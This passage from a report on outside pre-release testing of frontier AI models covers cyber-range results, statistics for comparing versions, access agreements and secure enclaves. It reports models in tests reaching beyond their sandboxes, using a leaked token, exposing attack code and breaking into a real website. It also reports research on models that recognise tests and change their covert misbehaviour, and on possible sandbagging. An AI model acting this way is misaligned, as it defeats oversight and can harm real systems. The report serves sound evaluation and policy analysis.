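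The contract can also require the evaluator to delete the transcripts. This limits what a later leak could expose, but doesn't affect a model that has already learned from them. Deletion also makes scoring mistakes harder to correct. If an evaluator later finds that its marking program rejected valid solutions, it can't re-mark the deleted attempts, and it may no longer have access to the version of the model that produced them. Deleting only the reasoning, and keeping the commands and final answers, would remove the part that copiers most want while preserving much of the evaluator's ability to recheck scores.

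## What repeated testing of successive versions reveals

Evaluators that delete their transcripts normally keep the scores. One score shows roughly how good a model is at the tested skill, and scores for successive versions also show how fast the developer's models are improving at it. Evaluators with early access see the newest score before the public does. How reliably the scores show this trend depends on the number of tasks and on whether anything besides the model changed between tests.

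### Britain's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, builds imitation company networks and asks models to break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Step counts can show progress long before any model finishes the attack.

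Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Both networks were small and undefended. AISI spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, built with the security firm SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on each computer. The models started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to obtain the stored password code of the research department's main administrator account. AISI had left no deliberate way in, as it had on the earlier networks.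 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run.

| Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
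| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

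A mistake in the router's settings made the task easier than AISI intended. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine. There was also no security team watching. If all three models had the same advantage, the mistake affects estimates of what they could do to a real company more than it affects the comparison between them.

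The results in the table are not all directly comparable. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and the April results come mostly from Anthropic's model while the December ones come from OpenAI's. Even the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may reflect a change of product tier as well as a new generation, because OpenAI now uses the name Sol for its cheaper line, with GPT-6 Sol costing a fifth as much per input token as GPT-6 Astra.

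Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the card put the model in OpenAI's top category of hacking ability. AISI could therefore have known the broad result four days before the public. The details, including that the new version took about a third of the time at 39% of the cost, stayed private until 1 December.

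### How big a difference has to be

Suppose an old version of a model solves 40% of 100 independent tasks and a new version solves 48% of another 100. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of tasks given to each version. The standard error is 7.0 percentage points, so the 8-point rise is hardly more than one standard error. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and chance would produce a gap of at least 8 points only about 3 times in 10,000.

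Giving both versions the same tasks can do a lot of the work of adding more. Much of the chance error comes from one version drawing easier tasks than the other, and this can't happen if the tasks are identical. Here is one way the same two scores could arise on 100 shared tasks:

| | Old version solves it | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| New version solves it | 38 | 10 |
| New version fails | 2 | 50 |

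Only the 12 tasks on which the versions disagree carry information about which is better. If b is the number that only the new version solves and c the number that only the old one solves, the standard error becomes:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 10 and c = 2, the standard error is 3.4 points, about as precise as giving each version its own set of 430 tasks. The benefit depends on how often the versions agree on a task. If the new version solved 24 tasks that the old one failed, and the old one solved 16 that the new one failed, the scores would still be 48% and 40%, but the standard error would be 6.3 points. The evaluator also has to keep the result of every task, because total scores don't show where the versions disagreed.

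*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 hacking challenges. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86, a rise of 23 percentage points. The standard error depends on how many challenges both models solved. It is 2.8 points if Astra solved everything that Sol did, and 4.6 points if they had no solved challenge in common, which is very unlikely. The rise is at least five standard errors in either case.

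AISI's networks provide far fewer data points. The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded six times on The Last Ones and the older one three times. This result alone is weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 37% of the time if the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The Zero Energy runs also don't show which Astra model is more reliable, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. The large gaps in time and cost are better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra improved.

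These calculations treat the tasks as independent, which they often aren't. If 1,000 tasks came in 100 groups of ten, and a model always solved all or none of a group, the test would be no more precise than one with 100 tasks. Repeating each task many times doesn't help much, since it only makes the result for that task more precise. For its larger set of short hacking tasks, AISI estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and measuring how much the result varies.

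### From scores to a forecast

AISI also turns scores on those short tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Experts actually did over a third of the tasks while AISI timed them, and AISI relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI then fits a curve to the best models of each period:

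H = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then in months and D is the number of months the horizon takes to double. AISI estimated D at 8 months in November 2025 and internally revised it to 4.7 in February 2026. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 at the faster one. AISI published the February estimate only after it had also tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. For at least several weeks, the British government therefore had a forecast of much faster growth than the one available to the public.

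The two new models then beat both trends. AISI couldn't say whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the models. Only six would take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Once a model gets everything right, its score can't show how much further its ability goes. The trend before Mythos was fairly stable. Leaving out any one model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

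It is less clear whether a series also helps predict the next release. If monthly checkpoints of one unreleased model scored 50%, 60%, 66% and 68%, the scores could be leveling off because training was nearly finished or because only very hard tasks were left. The developer might also delay the launch for reasons unrelated to ability. The request to test a model is probably a better clue. GPT-6.2 Astra launched within a week of AISI's first runs.

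If some skills improve more than others between versions, the difference may indicate what the developer has been training. A rise in hacking scores alone would suggest new training on hacking, while a rise in all scores would fit a larger or better base model. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra three sets of hacking tests and found the largest gain on the set built from real systems. That pattern would be useful to a competitor, but it has several possible explanations. A set with many unsolved tasks leaves more room for improvement, and better general reasoning could help most on long, unfamiliar problems. On Zero Energy, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on earlier networks. The change could come from training on security research or from broader improvements in planning and programming.

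Testers have a harder time tracking changes across versions when a developer gives them only one checkpoint, shortly before launch. They can still compare that checkpoint with earlier models on sale, if those models will attempt the tasks.

### What else changes between tests

A model's score depends on how many tokens it can use to think and act. AISI limits its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over the years. On the simulated networks, it allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving at that limit. Recent models gain the most from higher limits, so a low, fixed limit probably understates both the newest model's ability and the rate of progress. A new tokenizer can also change how much text fits within the limit. If it turns the same text into 20% more tokens, 2.5 million tokens hold about as much text as 2.1 million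 did before.

Prompting and tools matter in the same way. AISI runs its short tasks with a simple scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to the test computer and returns the results. It acknowledges that stronger scaffolds would raise scores, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. An evaluator that improves its scaffold between two tests has to retest the old model with the new scaffold, or it will credit the developer with gains that came from the scaffold. Retesting isn't always possible, because developers retire models.

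Refusals can even make a more capable version score lower than its predecessor. OpenAI reports that, on a set of prompts designed to get around safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If two versions had those refusal rates on an evaluator's tasks, and the old version solved 60% of the tasks it attempted while the new one solved 90%, the old version would score about 25% and the new one about 8%. Conversely, an unreleased checkpoint whose safety training is unfinished may look more capable than the final version because it attempts tasks that the final version would refuse.

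Switching off the filters around a model may not stop it from refusing requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work. A version for approved defenders, without the filters that OpenAI runs outside the model, responded to 2%. Nearly all the refusals therefore came from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model for the same kind of work, responded to 95%. To measure ability, an evaluator needs a model that responds about that often, and to measure a trend, the evaluator needs the same response rate in every version. A response can still fail at the task, so these percentages don't measure ability.

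A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Zero Energy has no real users and none of the clutter that builds up on a company's network, so a capable model might notice that it is being tested. If it then tried less hard, its score would understate its ability, and the trend across versions would also be distorted if newer versions recognised tests more often.

The developer chooses which checkpoint to submit. The two Mythos checkpoints shared a product name, and a tester who saw only the first would have concluded that the model couldn't finish Cooling Tower. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners got the newer one. A developer could submit an early checkpoint to make a product seem safer, or because the final one wasn't ready. A forecast based on release dates would then treat an older stage of training as the newest and make progress look slower than it was.

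### What kind of change the developer made

A higher score doesn't show whether the developer trained a new model or only adjusted the old one, but outputs can give more direct evidence. The single-letter test of Chauvin and colleagues can't identify the kind of change. However, an evaluator collecting a series of results can run it at the start and end of each evaluation to check whether the developer swapped the model partway through.

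Finlayson and colleagues propose to learn more about an update from the subspace, or flat slice, that contains all of a model's logits and is determined by its final matrix. In the toy model from the section on width, every list of logits has the form (a, b, a + b, 2a + b, a − b). Suppose a prompt produced (1, 2, 3, 4, −1) before an update and produces (2, 1, 3, 5, 1) after it. The new list still has that form, with a = 2 and b = 1, so the final matrix may be the same as before. The developer could have changed the hidden instructions or retrained only earlier layers. If the new list were (2, 1, 3, 5, 2), it would not have that form, which would mean the final matrix had changed.

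Evaluators can narrow the explanation further by measuring how much the old and new slices overlap. Some light retraining methods add a correction that changes a matrix in only a few directions. If the correction had 16 directions and the model were 4,096 wide, the two slices would share at least 4,080 directions. Full retraining would alter the whole matrix and leave no such exact overlap. However, developers often apply light retraining only to earlier layers, which leaves the slice unchanged and makes the update look the same as a change of instructions.

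Mapping a slice once makes later checks much cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the whole slice for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512, or $2,724 if the interface answers identical requests differently. After that, about 800 requests determine one complete list of logits, provided the slice hasn't changed. An evaluator could request a few more logits and see whether the old slice predicts them. At the prices they assumed, this would cost under a cent. The approach requires log probabilities that respond to logit bias.

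Li gets similar information from text alone, by asking two models about rare facts and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. Correct answers are less useful for this because any two well-read models will share many of them. But if there are 50 plausible founding years for a small town, two unrelated models that guess at random among them would pick the same year only 2% of the time. Frequent agreement on such errors suggests that the models inherited them from the same training. Li combines this with the overlap in what the models get right, measured as:

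J = (facts both models know) / (facts at least one of them knows)

If one version knows 60 of the facts, the next knows 70 and they share 50, J is 50/80, or 0.63.

Li reports that the two measures together distinguish three kinds of relationship between models, including between successive versions of closed models. Products that share weights agree most, for instance when a developer sells one model with different amounts of reasoning. A version made by further training an existing model keeps many of the old mistakes. A fully retrained model makes mostly new ones, even if the training data is similar. An evaluator could use this to check whether GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro really are the same model, which size estimates can't determine.

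The comparison needs many wrong answers, and cautious models give few. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave wrong answers to only about 8 of Li's 200 fifth-tier questions. Two models may also repeat the same error from a popular web page, and a model trained on another model's answers could pick up some of its mistakes. Mistakes about very obscure facts probably seldom spread through such training, because few of those facts would appear in the training transcripts. Asking all the questions costs about as little as Li's size test, so an evaluator could easily repeat the comparison for every version.

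### Anthropic's faster progress

Evaluators can't tell from scores or wrong answers why a developer's models are improving faster. More computing power, more researchers, better data and AI systems that do part of the research could all produce the same rise in scores. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, had access to Anthropic's internal data when it tried to separate these causes. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

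Outside testers could have estimated the first of these findings, but only slowly. Earlier in 2026, AISI calculated from METR's public results that the length of software tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortened this only to 4.0 months, although the model was far above the trend in AISI's own hacking tests. Testers might have needed several more releases to tell a lasting change from one unusually good model, and no number of releases would have shown them how much of the change came from AI doing research.

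Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic allowed METR to publish it but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

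## Testing before release in the United States and Britain

METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to show it. Developers in the United States and Britain generally take part in pre-release testing voluntarily and negotiate their own terms. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees these contracts, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes. Outsiders have to use announcements, company posts and details in testers' results to work out what testers receive.

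### The American agreements

On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier, making five developers in all, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had by then done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total seems to include tests of models already on sale, and NIST gives no separate figure for pre-release tests.

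Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in the testing, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. A developer that submits a model to CAISI may therefore be showing it to other agencies too. NIST doesn't say which agencies may keep the transcripts or what else they may use them for.

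The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST doesn't say whether this means that officials send classified questions to the developer's servers over a secure connection or that the model runs on government computers. The second arrangement would put the weights on machines the developer doesn't control, which goes far beyond query access.

One stated aim of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". To compare American models with foreign ones, officials need to know how good the American ones are and how fast they are improving. Getting this information is therefore part of the government's purpose in testing, though a developer might regard it as a side effect. American companies may not mind their own government knowing it, but Britain's AISI learns similar things about OpenAI's and Anthropic's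 models on behalf of a foreign, though friendly, government.

### British and private testers

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It has received two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and versions of other models with their hacking safeguards switched off. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, which screen requests and replies for misuse. The companies also shared details of how the safeguards were built, their known weaknesses and the scores the classifiers produced.

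Testers usually have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 lasted four days.

OpenAI has described its dealings with private testers in more detail than most developers have. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it says it provided early checkpoints, selected internal test results and versions with fewer safeguards. Some testers could read the model's raw reasoning. Where necessary, OpenAI kept no record of the testers' prompts and answers. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. OpenAI doesn't say in the post which organisation received which kind of access, or whether any of them got log probabilities.

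Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 METR evaluation as one recent case in which a tester saw reasoning traces. OpenAI also told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. It gave this assurance without the results, so METR had to take it on trust.

OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements and must get the company's approval before they publish. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester discovers by using them. The tester may use this information only for the work OpenAI has commissioned. That wording probably covers a model's width or training cutoff if a tester works it out from the outputs.

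Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial findings from a version on general release, but not from one that was never released to the public. Like the idea of added exposure, the contract roughly separates what any customer could learn from what only a tester could. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and doesn't say whether government testers accept the same terms.

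### Which channels testers have

The methods for inferring a model's properties depend on particular channels, and testers don't necessarily get all of them.

| Channel | Testers before release | Customers after release |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes, sometimes with safeguards removed | Yes, with safeguards |
| Token counts | Yes, in at least some AISI tests | Yes, on most services |
| Log probabilities | In some past cases; undisclosed for current models | On some models, but few flagships |
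| Logit bias | Undisclosed | On some OpenAI models |
| Response time | Yes, unless the developer delays replies | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | Raw traces for some testers | Summaries or nothing |
| Query volume | Large in AISI's tests; limits undisclosed | As much as they pay for, within rate limits |

AISI published how many tokens GPT-6.2 Astra used on its hardest simulated network and how long the runs took, so it must be able to count tokens. Testers can infer almost nothing about the model's depth from these figures, which cover many hours of work by an agent. To infer depth, they would have to time single replies to long prompts, which ordinary query access allows.

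Charnock and colleagues list log probabilities and control over sampling among the kinds of access developers have previously given outsiders. Their examples date from 2022 and 2023, when ordinary OpenAI customers could also get log probabilities, so they don't show that testers now receive more than customers do. Neither OpenAI nor NIST says whether testers get logit bias, the setting that makes the model's width easy to measure.

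AISI has allowed a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated network. A limit on query volume high enough to allow such tests could still prevent NightVision's width estimate, but not its timing step or Li's factual questions, which use far fewer tokens.

### What testing adds

Added exposure is what testing reveals beyond what customers could learn once the model is on sale. For most inferences, testers only learn the same things earlier. From the day GPT-6.2 Astra launched, any customer could count the tokens in a set of strings, ask about dated events or try obscure factual questions for a few dollars. If AISI had used the same methods during its test, it would have known the results at most a week before customers could.

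Some methods are too slow for early access to give a tester a head start over rivals. Estimating a model's width with NightVision would take months, so a tester with a week of access couldn't finish before launch. A rival can also keep studying a released model for as long as it is on sale, under fewer restrictions than a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

If a model never goes on sale, testers keep their lead over the public indefinitely. Some of the models CAISI tested were still unreleased in May 2026, and the public can't use Claude Mythos Preview, though some of Anthropic's partners can. Testers also keep this lead with intermediate checkpoints. A tester with several checkpoints could see how quickly a model improved during training, while a customer who compares two products can see only how much the developer improved between launches.

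Customers don't get the outputs of reduced-safeguard models either. They may get some similar answers by tricking the released model, but this takes effort and the developer may notice. Raw reasoning traces also remain unavailable to customers after release, and they are the withheld output most useful to someone training a copy. Testers may also receive documents about safeguards and internal results, which can be very sensitive, but the developer knows exactly what it has shared.

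How much a tester gains from a given kind of access also depends on what customers get, and that has changed. In 2023, a tester with log probabilities from an OpenAI model had little that customers lacked. If OpenAI gave a tester log probabilities from GPT-6 Astra today, the tester would have something customers can't get. When developers stop offering a kind of access to the public, giving it to testers becomes more sensitive.

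### Whether a few weeks matter

A developer might reply that a week is a long time in this market. Copiers act quickly, as MiniMax did when it switched to a new Claude model.

Estimates of the pace of progress give a rough idea of how much a rival would gain by learning about a model early. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, as in the estimate that Bucknall and colleagues cite, a week of progress reduces it by about 2% and four weeks by about 8%. On AISI's hacking tasks, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate, or grew about 3% in a week and 15% in four weeks. A rival that learned everything about a new model a week early would therefore gain little technically, and it would gain even less from learning only the model's width or tokenizer. A four-week lead would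 help more, but the rival would need much of that time to act on what it had learned.

Commercial decisions can be made faster. A company that knew a competitor would launch a better model within a week could bring forward its own announcement or cut its prices. It would need only the launch date and a rough idea of the scores, which every tester has without inferring anything. Withholding log probabilities would not protect that information, so the developer has to tell few people and rely on them to keep it confidential.

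Some evaluators test models for competing companies. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the leading developers on their pre-release tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that such evaluators could unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. Someone who has tested two unreleased models knows which is better, and may find it hard to ignore this when advising either company.

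Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers at least 20 working days, the period that the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Compared with a week, that would give testers about four times as long to learn what customers could find out after release. It would also give them time to build new tests and repeat failed ones, which Charnock and colleagues say testers rarely have now.

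### Leaks on record

No public report describes a developer's secrets reaching a rival or a foreign government through an official pre-release test in the United States or Britain. The nearest cases involve other kinds of access. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone published them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Query access would not have given the researchers those files. Hurel and colleagues also mention a contractor that left open a folder listing websites for use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The contractor was a supplier rather than a tester, and there is no evidence that anyone misused the folder.

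However, test environments have failed. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents. AISI had begun a hacking test on 25 July with internet access enabled and the model's hacking classifiers turned off. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the simulated networks. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models.

In one, Sol used an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that the other developer's agent had left in public view. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, with attack code on it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The server didn't work as the model intended, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

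The second incident happened at Irregular, the security company. A mistake in the settings connected its tests to the internet, and the fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the test.

OpenAI's account describes no loss of information about its models in either case. But the AISI incident made material from a test of a reduced-safeguard model publicly accessible. An agent that can accidentally publish attack code could also publish a transcript.

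The lack of reported leaks is only weak evidence that none has happened. Hurel and colleagues point out that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that developers disclose few incidents. Inference is also harder to notice than theft, because a tester could identify a tokenizer or estimate a model's size months later from saved transcripts, without ever sending the developer an unusual request.

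### The dispute over deeper access

Developers and evaluators broadly agree that outside testing is useful, but disagree about how much access it requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, set out the developers' position in a 2025 report. It said that testers should get only the minimum information necessary, and should show that they can handle sensitive information before they receive it. It also said that developers should protect training data and weights, and that exactly replicating a developer's own tests may be impossible if it would reveal company secrets.

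In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of each kind of access. They rate query access, which in their scheme includes logits and raw reasoning, as a medium risk for theft of the model, a low risk for working out how the developer built it and a high risk for finding ways around its safeguards. They rate access to test data and results as a medium risk for working out how the developer built the model, since results can show a developer's "development trajectory".

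These ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and they cover private testers rather than government regulators. The medium rating for theft looks too low by the report's own definitions. A risk counts as high if the access is a primary means of attack, and querying is the primary means of stealing a model through distillation. The rating may be lower because the category also includes theft of the weights, where queries help little.

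Hurel and colleagues recommend secure storage of transcripts, automatic expiry of access, reviews of query patterns, and contracts that ban testers from logging outputs for distillation. Reviews would be difficult if the developer has agreed to keep no record of the queries. A program could still check queries as they arrive, but nobody could investigate them later.

After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and sets rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. The changes are meant to keep models inside the test environment. Closer monitoring and a more precise scope would also make it easier to spot a tester who was measuring something outside that scope.

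Evaluators mostly argue that their access is too shallow. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, checkpoints, reduced-safeguard versions, raw reasoning |
| 2 | Also log probabilities, fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, classifier responses |
| 3 | Also activations, gradients and all logits |

They think developers could offer the second level today but acknowledge that log probabilities can reveal a model's width. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

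The best evidence that queries are not enough comes from models that recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment that required editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked, which ordinary query access doesn't allow. When researchers removed the parts where o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

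Even evaluators who can read a model's raw reasoning may miss signs that it recognises a test. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of this 0.8% of the time, but internal signs without any mention in the text 6.5% of the time, so an evaluator who reads only text would miss most cases. This is a good argument for access to activations when testing whether a model behaves well only while it is being watched, but a weaker one for tests of ability. AISI needed only queries to show that both Astra models could break into its hardest network, although a model that deliberately underperformed could have hidden this ability.

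The two sides also disagree about who should justify decisions about access. Under the Frontier Model Forum's principle, a tester has to show why each piece of information is necessary. Apollo Research wants outside testers to get access equivalent to that of the company's own testers, unless the company can show that the outside testers don't need it. Apollo, an evaluator, would benefit from its rule, just as the Forum's members benefit from theirs.

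Developers could compromise, with little downside for themselves, by providing log probabilities but keeping logit bias off. If a model would choose a certain answer 30% of the time, an evaluator who repeats the question 100 times can measure that rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A single log probability gives it almost exactly. The advantage is smaller if the model reasons first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to write. The evaluator doesn't need logit bias for this as long as the answer is among the likely tokens that the interface lists. Without logit bias, a tester who wanted to find the model's width would need a method as resource-intensive as NightVision.

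### Hiding each side's secrets from the other

Evaluators also have secrets, especially their test questions, which they don't want developers to train on. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), usually either the evaluator gives the developer the questions or the developer gives the evaluator the weights. Google DeepMind and several partners tried to avoid both by using a secure enclave, a computing environment in which the chip encrypts the memory.

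*Double Blind Evals* (2026), by Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, explains the procedure. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code, and sends the results to whichever party they have chosen. The cloud company that owns the machine can't read the enclave's memory unless it conspires with the chip's manufacturer.

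If either side wants to hide some of its code, the software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

An earlier trial in 2024 used no real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which was already public, and AISI supplied code that drew on a public set of biology questions. Each side could approve or refuse every computation. The test took under two hours to run, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

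In the 2026 pilot, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, taken from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit that develops PySyft, the software used in the pilot.

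The pilot still required AVERI to trust Google to some extent, and AVERI accepted this. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders can't check the operating system's fingerprint by rebuilding it exactly, because the build uses private keys. A Google service also signed and verified the reports on what software was running.

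The enclave protects the developer's weights, but a tester who only sends queries never has them anyway. It does little to prevent inference from outputs. AVERI staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, and answers to suitable questions would have let them estimate the model's size or training cutoff. Because Google couldn't see the questions, it would have been less able to spot suspicious ones than with an ordinary interface, and spotting them is one of a developer's few defences against inference. The two sides could partly make up for this by having the approved code limit the number of questions and the length of answers.

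The enclave itself may reveal some things about the model. Trask and colleagues report that the pilot used a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were in that memory at one byte each, the model has fewer than 80 billion parameters, or fewer than 160 billion at half a byte. Anyone can work out this rough upper limit on a commercial model's size from the published set-up. A larger model would need more processors, and their number would similarly hint at its size. The enclave also provides a known processor with no other users, which is close to the conditions in which Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision. Timing would therefore work better there than on a commercial service if the evaluator's code could read a clock.

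Letting the evaluator inspect more of the developer's code would reduce the need for trust, but the code that runs a model also reveals its architecture. Trask and colleagues mention, as future work, software that could hide the architecture. They also plan to extend the method to models that need many machines. The method's computing overhead is under 5%, and they say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. Those could easily take longer than the week testers often have with an unreleased model.

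*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes using similar hardware to let evaluators analyse signals from inside the model as well as its text, without seeing its weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information leaves the enclave. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the part evaluators would work with.

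*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement in which each side learns only the final result. This would hide the text, the reasoning and the token counts, leaving nothing useful for training a copy. But if an evaluator used Li's factual questions as the test, the score would still provide an estimate of the model's size.

Limiting how much information leaves the enclave protects large secrets much better than small ones. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, take up 64 billion bits. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, so nobody could extract the weights through scores. But if a model's width is a multiple of 128 and no greater than 16,384, there are only 128 possibilities, which take 7 bits. An evaluator whose code could measure the width could disguise it as a single score. To prevent this,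 the developer would have to check what the score measures, which the evaluator may want to keep secret.

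## The European Commission's power to demand access

Testers in the United States and Britain get the access that developers agree to give them. Until August 2026, the European Commission also depended on companies to volunteer access, as OpenAI did when it offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since 2 August, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand access and fine developers that refuse. The Commission can ask for far more than a query interface, including the model's weights.

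### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The power covers general-purpose AI models, which include all the leading language models. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

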